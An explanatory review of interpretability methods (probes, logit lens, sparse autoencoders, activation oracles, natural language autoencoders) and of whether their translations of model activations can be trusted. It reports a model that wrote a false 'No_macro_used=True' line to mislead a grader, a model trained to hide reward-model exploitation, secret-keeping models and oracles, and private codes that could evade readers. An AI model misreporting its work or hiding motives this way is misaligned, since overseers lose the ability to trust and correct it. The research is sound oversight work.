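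*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that the agreement between vision and language models was weak. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same item as most similar to a car because the collection contains few other cars. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car at the same angle, and the language model a caption about the same make. When the collection grew to 15 million items, agreement between the two kinds of model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

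When the nearest 1% of items counted as neighbours, agreement between the models stayed steady however large the collection was. The models therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, those with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models than the others did.

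Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate its similarity scores. Wide networks score higher on some measures by chance, and deep ones offer more layers from which to pick the best match. After correcting for both, the researchers found little evidence that networks share an overall arrangement, but the networks still agreed about near neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain that such results can coexist because overlap between neighbours is a weak form of agreement, and the hypothesis requires a much stronger one.

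Two recent papers are more favourable to the hypothesis. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that newer language models continue the original trend if the captions are clean and informative. Poor captions may therefore explain part of the levelling off that Koepke and colleagues saw. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that, under certain conditions, separately trained networks learn the same representation apart from a rotation. Their networks learn from pairs of observations of the same scene. One text-trained network with 109 million parameters matched image models' representations more closely than any language model they tested, including some with 72 billion. But this result also suggests that predicting the next token, as language models learn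 to do, is an inefficient way to reach a shared representation.

Language models resemble one another, but perhaps not in the ways that matter most for oversight. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that they were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer, and on hard problems that they got wrong. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Some of the resemblance must therefore come from the models' shared design rather than from what they have learned about the world.

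*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that similar structure also doesn't settle what an activation is about. Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they agree with people. Gemma and Gemini both interpret "lack" as brevity, so they share a concept that their users don't. The colour result is better evidence of human-like concepts, but people have many words for colours. Any concepts without words are more likely to lie in the finer detail, where Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement.

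Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between people and machines to widen once machines can do things that people can't. AlphaZero seems to support them. It isn't a counterexample to the Platonic hypothesis, though, because Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that have to do well at many tasks, and accept that a specialised system might find useful shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world. A language model that learns from a broad range of text and then spends months practising mathematics and programming is partly general and partly specialised, so the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about the concepts it picks up while practising.

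## How are a network's internal states translated into words?

Researchers have five main ways to put a network's internal states into words. The simplest gives one number for one property, while the wordiest, a natural language autoencoder, writes several short paragraphs. All five depend on words or labels people already have, so they may translate a concept that has no word into a near match or miss it entirely.

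Take the activation at the question mark in "What is 23 × 17?". This table shows what each method might produce from it.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What might come out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of one property | "Multiplication: 0.97" |
| Logit lens | Nothing | "391", "161", "390" |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labels for the patterns it finds | "Arithmetic" (strong), "numbers near 400" (weak) |
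| Activation oracle | A question | "The model is multiplying two numbers." |
| Natural language autoencoder | Nothing | A few short paragraphs about a sum that needs a three-digit answer |

### Linear probes

A linear probe checks for one property that a developer has chosen in advance. To detect multiplication, the developer would collect activations from many prompts and label each one "multiplying" or "not multiplying". They would then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* in the formula

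*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the activation and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. The calculation takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every token.

The developer could ask the model instead. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) calls this a reasonable baseline when computing time is plentiful, but finds that probing can do much better with enough training examples.

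A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) also warns that the network may never use the information a probe finds.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which found the 30, 40 and 70 in Coconut's vectors for Carmen's puzzles, needs no training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes it as

LLₖ(*h*) = topₖ(*W* norm(*h*))

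The model already applies both parts of this formula to its final activation. It uses norm to rescale the activation and the matrix *W* to turn the result into one score per token. The lens applies both to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the *k* tokens with the highest scores, where *k* is commonly 30.

This works only if a pattern of numbers means roughly the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. In early layers it often doesn't, and the lens returns noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation alters the final activations at that token and later ones. They averaged these measurements over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. The Jacobian lens then computes *W* norm(*Jh*) instead of *W* norm(*h*).

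While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lens still produced mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

Both lenses return lists of single tokens, though the Jacobian lens has extensions for longer phrases. A list containing "Russian" and "user" doesn't show whether the user is Russian or is asking about Russia.

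### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary from a large collection of activations. It rebuilds each activation as a sum

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction in the activations, called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength. Training makes the sum as close to *h* as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) keep the other strengths at zero by allowing only *k* features to be active at a time. They note that the dictionary of features has to be very large because language models learn so many concepts.

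The features come without names, so a person or another model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and labels it according to what they have in common. If the passages mention burrows, carrots and long ears, the label will probably be "rabbits". But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label may fail on new text because it describes something that only tends to accompany what the feature does.

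Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature activated before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". The features in this experiment came from a related kind of dictionary, but the same test works for features from a sparse autoencoder.

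Some clearly labelled features have only a small effect on a model's output. Munigety studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". A sparse autoencoder found features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still chose the right name in 98% of tests when fifteen were removed at once. Those fifteen accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, while the autoencoder's full set of features accounted for 99.7%. A developer who looked only at the features with obvious labels would have missed most of what the activations contained.

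Labelling is also slow. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes language models that label a feature from its direction alone, without any passages. Software inserts the direction into the labelling model's activations as the model processes its instructions.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains a question and one placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, software changes the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder to

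*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the activation to be read and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula gives *v* the same length as *h* before adding it, so that activations of any size have a similar effect.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about hidden instructions that the other model received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, a task that researchers can create from any text.

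Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 versions of Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, though it had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. The best earlier method of reading activations named the word 4% of the time. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks.

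Activation oracles are less reliable outside such tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that further questioning produced made-up details. Some apparent successes came from text inversion, in which an oracle works out the nearby text from the activation and answers from that, so a developer who already has the transcript learns nothing new.

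Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made the oracles' answers less vague by using better training questions and activations from several layers. They also filtered out guesses by taking ten answers and accepting a word only if at least eight agreed on it. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, while 94.3% of the accepted words were right. Only about a fifth of the cases passed this filter, so a developer would get no answer in the rest.

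Training an oracle further on a few narrow tasks never made it better than a linear probe, so a developer with one fixed question and plenty of labelled examples may not need an oracle.

An oracle can also learn to withhold the same information as the model it reads. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles trained on the activations of secret-keeping models. These oracles could find the secret word but did not reveal it. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it reads, so developers may need to start from a version without the secret, which they may not have.

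### How a natural language autoencoder works

Probes and oracles depend on a developer knowing what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

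1. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. Software puts the activation *h* where one token's embedding would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer *h* came from. Software takes the reconstructor's activation at its last token, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to get a rebuilt activation, AR(*z*).

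Training tries to make the rebuilt activation match the original. It minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

*h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A perfect NLA would score 1, and one no better than guessing the average would score 0.

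The verbaliser and the reconstructor can't do this task as unmodified copies of the model. The verbaliser writes nonsense because it was never trained to take an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries, a step called a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five things a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next word. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

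Claude guesses the summaries from the text, without access to any activations. The next stage doesn't use these summaries. The verbaliser describes new activations, and the reconstructor learns from each description by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring AR(*z*) closer to *h*.

The verbaliser has to learn by reinforcement learning, because changing its weights slightly doesn't change a description slightly. It changes the probability of writing each possible description. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns the reward

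*r* = −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Training then raises the probability of descriptions that scored above the group's average. The two models train at the same time, but the reward treats the reconstructor as fixed within each step.

This reward does not favour English, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore also use a Kullback–Leibler penalty, like the one that can slow drift in a model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld explain that this penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to what it was after the warm start.

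By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

FVE measures how well a description rebuilds a list of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true. Descriptions often include confabulations, which are fluent claims that the evidence does not support. A better FVE doesn't guarantee a more useful description either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, and tested them throughout training. Every score improved over the first 100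 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell, including one for describing how the model had silently solved mathematics problems. The verbaliser may have replaced such details with others that helped the reconstructor more.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

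At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. The researchers then did the following:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They gave the original and edited descriptions to the reconstructor, which produced an activation for each.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second to get a difference, Δ. Errors that the reconstructor made in both should largely cancel out.
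4. They added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break and let it write the second line.

The new activation was

*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With α at 0.5 or more, so that the push was at least half as long as the activation itself, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

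The method succeeded only about half the time. Some lines came out muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the failures may occur because the plan matters most in another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructor rebuilds it imperfectly. Replacing the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used the layer where earlier research had located the plan. So the choice of layer is probably part of the problem.

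The experiment shows that the description contained something connected to the rhyme, but it may not show that the description included a plan, because adding a "mouse" vector might make any model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and used the difference to steer the model as before. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned any odd number.

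Even this result has limits. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers in the first place, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld add that the vector might act like a new instruction, so the model's response doesn't show that the original activation represented a belief about rewards.

### Why Claude replied in Russian

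The most useful early result came from a fault that appeared while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language, and the replies didn't show why.

In one case, the model's Russian reply didn't seem to depend on the prompt's mention of vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian.

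The researchers then looked at five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began to use it. They rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbaliser wasn't naming languages at random.

This led the researchers to suspect that some Russian prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their example replies were left in Russian. Such examples would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's original language. The researchers searched the data and found some.

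A developer might have guessed the cause without an NLA. But an activation oracle needs a question, and few people would have thought to ask whether the model mistook an English speaker for a Russian. Even if someone had asked, the oracle might have answered yes only because the question suggested it. The NLA was given no such question, so its repeated mentions of Russian are better evidence.

### An audit with a known answer

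Diagnosing real faults doesn't show how often a method succeeds, because nobody knows how many causes it missed. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden motive and an investigator has to find it.

The model was a version of Haiku 3.5 that did strange things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, the investigator had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited these biases, not just that it added chocolate to recipes.

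The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use various tools. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not see the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for reading activations.

In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to produce a strange recipe and applied the NLA to the reply. Some of the NLA's outputs described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting chocolate with the model's other habits. Neither tool had been trained on the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them.

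NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They gave no benefit to agents that could search only the early part, which contained the invented documents, because those agents found the documents almost immediately. NLAs helped agents connect odd habits to a motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

The agents with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of audits, so an agent's failure to find a hidden motive would be weak evidence that the model has none. Here too, the results depended on which layer the NLA read. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Only descriptions from a layer just before the middle connected the biases to reward models.

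### What the outputs left out

NLAs showed developers three things they could not have read in the model's output at the time: the plan for the rhyme before the model carried it out, an assumption about the user who got Russian replies, and a reason for the strange behaviour in the audit. NLAs also suggest that models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so.

Another example comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one task forbade macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program, which anyone reading the program could see was false. In the NLA's descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader. The model's own text never mentioned this purpose. The interpretation is plausible, but the descriptions alone don't prove it.

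Sometimes a model can't say what its activations contain when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of a writer. They gave it either the text or only NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from its reading of the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The advantage may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

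NLAs can also describe how training has changed a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt through an original model and a version trained to keep a secret word. They subtracted one activation from the other and gave the difference to the verbaliser. For most of the secret-keeping models, the description included the word. The most informative activations came from before the user's message, so the researchers could find the word before the model had written anything.

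A verbaliser trains only on whole activations, so it might not be able to describe the difference between two of them. The researchers tested this with word puzzles such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". When they did the same arithmetic with activations, the verbaliser's descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also got reasonable labels for some sparse-autoencoder features by giving them to a verbaliser, though they didn't know why it worked.

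The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Developers usually have to choose a few passages, and may choose the wrong ones. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations from up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped them notice when Qwen had made up a fact, because the signs were spread over a whole passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because those showed up mainly at one point.

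An NLA can also leave out information in the activation. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design helped much, and they suggested that the activations might contain little information about the hint's effect. Denamganaï's experiments on two other small models point to a different explanation. A linear probe could detect from the activation that a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Developers worried about hints should therefore train a probe to detect their influence, even if they have an NLA.

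## How can one tell whether such a translation is true?

The best way to tell is to check the translation against evidence that the translator's training didn't use. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is rewarded for rebuilding an activation from a description. A high score shows that the description contains enough to rebuild the activation, but the words may not mean what a reader takes them to mean. In tests so far, readers of NLA descriptions could usually tell which conversation an activation came from, but they were much worse at telling a true claim about that conversation from a false one.

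### A swap that the score cannot detect

Suppose a model is reading a story about a cat, and an NLA's verbaliser describes one of the model's activations as "a cat asleep on a mat". The reconstructor turns this description back into an activation close to the original. Over many such activations, the NLA's fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7.

Someone could add two small programs to this system. One swaps "cat" and "dog" in everything the verbaliser writes, so the description becomes "a dog asleep on a mat". The other swaps them back before the reconstructor reads the text. The reconstructor receives the same text as before and rebuilds the same activation, so the FVE is still 0.7. But a person who reads the description now thinks the story is about a dog.

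Denamganaï proved that this works for any relabelling that can be undone, however many words it changes. Write *V*(*h*) for the verbaliser's description of activation *h*, *R* for the reconstructor, σ for the relabelling and σ⁻¹ for the step that undoes it. Then

*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

The relabelling and its reversal cancel out, so every score based on the rebuilt activation stays the same. Similarly, Paul Revere's signal would have worked as well with two lanterns for land instead of one, if both sides had agreed on it. But the relabelling does affect whether a person understands the descriptions, because that depends on whether they give the words the same meanings as the NLA does. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly.

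The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words. Their warm start and the penalty on drifting from it make a wholesale swap unlikely. But if one happened, the score would not reveal it.

### Good reconstruction from false claims

Researchers have trained an NLA that reconstructs well even though almost everything it writes is implausible. In a 2026 experiment that Denamganaï describes, they trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the example descriptions in the warm start, which were sensible for the first and deliberately implausible for the second. The two finished with nearly the same FVE, 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's.

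Reinforcement learning barely raised the share of plausible claims from the NLA with the bad start, which began at 0.08%. It lowered the other NLA's share, which was 21% just after the warm start.

Confabulations are also common in the NLAs Anthropic has released for open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split NLA descriptions into separate claims and compare each claim with the text the model under study had read. In four released NLAs, 76% to 93% of the claims either had no support in the text or contradicted it. These figures may overstate the problem, because a correct claim about a model's plans would also count as unsupported if nothing in the text revealed those plans.

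Some of the claims are plainly wrong, though. One text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly mentioned somebody's "actual full name", but gave it as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell.

False details like these may still help the reconstructor. "Kristopher Ellis" is the wrong name, but it shows that the text has just given a person's name. The descriptions were also informative enough that a language model that saw only them could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

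In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on specific claims by replacing each of 1,517 claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect reconstruction, only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. The real share is probably higher, because in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score also largely held after paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject.

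Šekrst and Geld explain why this matters with an invented description of an activation: it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to locate the activation. If so, replacing the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score. An overseer would be interested mainly in the claim about what the model is doing, which the score doesn't check.

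### Recognising a conversation and judging a claim about it

An NLA's training is a kind of referential game in which the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation the verbaliser was given. An overseer has to choose between different accounts of the same activation, for example one in which the model plans to copy a file and one in which it plans to delete it, but the reconstructor never has to do this in training.

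Denamganaï therefore predicted that NLA descriptions would help readers recognise a conversation but not judge claims about it. The test used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with 96 and 93 real conversations between people and a chatbot. It worked like this:

1. A language model read each conversation and wrote short, true accounts of four aspects of it, such as its topic and what the user did.
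2. The same model edited each account into as many as eight fluent rivals, changing one or two claims in each. In one rival, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a "time-traveling adventure".
3. Filters removed any rival whose new words appeared in the conversation, and any that a judge with the transcript did not reject.
4. A different language model acted as the reader. It saw the true account mixed in with its rivals, and had to choose using only an NLA's description of one activation from the end of the conversation.

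To test recognition, Denamganaï replaced the rivals with true accounts of other conversations.

The score was the share of rivals that the reader ranked below the true account. Because editing can leave traces, a reader might beat chance without using the description at all. Denamganaï measured this by repeating each test with a description from the wrong conversation, and reported

gain = (*A* − *F*) ÷ (1 − *F*)

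where *A* is the score with the right description and *F* is the score with the wrong one. A gain of 0% means that the description didn't help, and 100% means that it led to perfect choices. On near-identical accounts of Qwen's conversations, the reader scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, so the gain was 0.052 ÷ 0.437, or 12%.

| What the reader saw | Gain when recognising the conversation | Gain when rejecting near-identical false accounts |
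|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | 99.7% |
| NLA description, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| NLA description, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma | 60% | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens, Gemma | 21% | 7% |
| Logit lens tokens, Qwen | 6% | 2% |

The reader made almost no mistakes with the transcript, so the questions had clear answers. With NLA descriptions it recognised most conversations, but the descriptions helped little when the accounts differed by only a claim or two. The oracle might have done better with more specific questions, since Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text."

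Part of the problem may be that one activation near the end of a conversation doesn't hold every detail of what came before. A linear probe that read Qwen's activations directly had much the same problem, with gains of 74% for recognition and 17% for rejecting false accounts. Dingeto also found that probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject.

An overseer who has the transcript wouldn't need an NLA for questions like these. Denamganaï proved that when the transcript settles a question, the activation can't contain more information about the answer than the transcript does, and the description can't contain more than the activation. But if descriptions can't reliably settle even these easy cases, where anyone could check the claims, there is little reason to trust them on claims that nobody can check.

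### Do the verbaliser and reconstructor share a private code?

A private code between an NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor could also have caused these results. The two train together, so the verbaliser might use words in a way that only the reconstructor can decode.

Dingeto found such codes in a toy setting, where the true facts were known because software built every text from a template. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser used some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A second reconstructor, which had never trained with that verbaliser, relied on the true claims as the original did, but much less on the false wording. The share of coded claims that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

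Paraphrasing is another way to look for a code. If someone translated the "dog" in the earlier example into French, the program that swaps English words back would not change it back to "cat". The reconstructor would then rebuild a dog instead of a cat, and the score would fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

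Denamganaï got a similar result for Qwen's NLA when another model reworded its descriptions. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation only 2% of the way towards that of an unrelated conversation, while shuffling the words moved it 15%. However, about one rewording in 20 moved it more than 25%, even though a judge had accepted it as having the same meaning, and a person reading the text couldn't have told which ones these were.

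To test whether private codes affected a reader's choices, Denamganaï used the reconstructors as readers. A reconstructor turned the description and every account into activations, then favoured the account whose activation was closest to the description's. Qwen's own reconstructor gained 17.8% on near-identical accounts. Gemma's reconstructor gained 18.1% from the same descriptions, although it had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, so there was no sign of a private code.

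Gemma's NLA did show signs of one. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more from the NLA's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did. The advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, and it is still unclear why.

Private codes can't explain the general failure, because Qwen's NLA failed without any sign of one. Gemma's own reconstructor could decode whatever code its paired model used, and still gained only about 22%. Even with a perfect dictionary of an NLA's private usage, people would probably still struggle to judge individual claims.

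### A hint that changed the answer

NLAs would be most useful for facts that a transcript doesn't settle, such as why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï tested one such fact by having Qwen and Gemma answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter.

Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint. If the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D and Qwen switches to D, the hint caused the answer. If the professor instead favours B and Qwen answers B, the hint didn't change the answer. In both transcripts, a hint names a letter and the model gives that letter. Telling the two cases apart requires the run without the hint, which no reader saw.

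A linear probe could often detect the difference in the activation just before the answer. Given one answer that a hint had caused and one that it hadn't, the probe correctly identified which was which 73% and 72% of the time for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 87% and 76% for Gemma, where chance would be 50%. The Qwen figures may be slightly too high, because Denamganaï tried nine positions and used the one where Qwen's probe did best.

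The NLAs' descriptions at the same position were about the question and the moment of answering. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no reader gained more than 8% from them in telling whether the hint had mattered. Activation oracles and the logit lens did no better.

Descriptions did mention the hint's content when Denamganaï took the activation from the end of the hint. But they mentioned it whether or not the hint later changed the answer, as expected, since the model hadn't reached the question yet. An overseer could therefore miss the hint by reading descriptions from only one position, and reading them from every position might reveal the hint without showing whether it affected the answer.

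The result covers one kind of influence on two fairly small models. It is still a warning against treating an NLA's silence as reassurance.

### Which claims deserve more trust

Readers are less likely to be misled if they rely on a description's general themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6's NLA against the text the model was reading. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, with a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA got the subject right but incorrectly described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals. This fits Denamganaï's finding that descriptions are better for recognising a conversation than for judging details.

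Repetition is another useful sign. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Seeing "Russian" in dozens of descriptions is therefore better evidence than seeing it once. But the descriptions aren't independent, because one verbaliser writes them all. Denamganaï cites research in which verbalisers often reported information of their own rather than information from the other model, so a verbaliser could repeat the same error at every token.

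The reconstructor provides weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be reliable for a single claim. It also doesn't show that the score rewards truth itself, because deleting a false claim did more harm when the claim was related to the text than when it wasn't. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest.

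These rules of thumb all come from claims about the text, which researchers could check. Nobody knows whether they hold equally well for claims about a model's plans or motives. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to read for themes and then confirm them by other means is most reliable in the cases that need it least. There may be no other way to confirm that a model has a hidden aim.

### Evidence from outside the description

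Šekrst and Geld compare the problem with a 2005 experiment in which people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice, and gave fluent reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The experimenters knew the reasons were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice. An NLA's description needs a similar independent check.

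Researchers can test a description by changing the model's activations. For example, steering Claude with an edited description made it give odd numbers more often. If the original description were unrelated to Claude's choice, the edit should have had no more effect than a random change. This is a better test than reconstruction because the model's behaviour can show that the description is wrong.

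Researchers can also check a description against the results of a different method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. To check this, the researchers made an attribution graph, which estimates how much different features contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before Claude used the calculator, and it outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

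The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but does not settle the question of deception.

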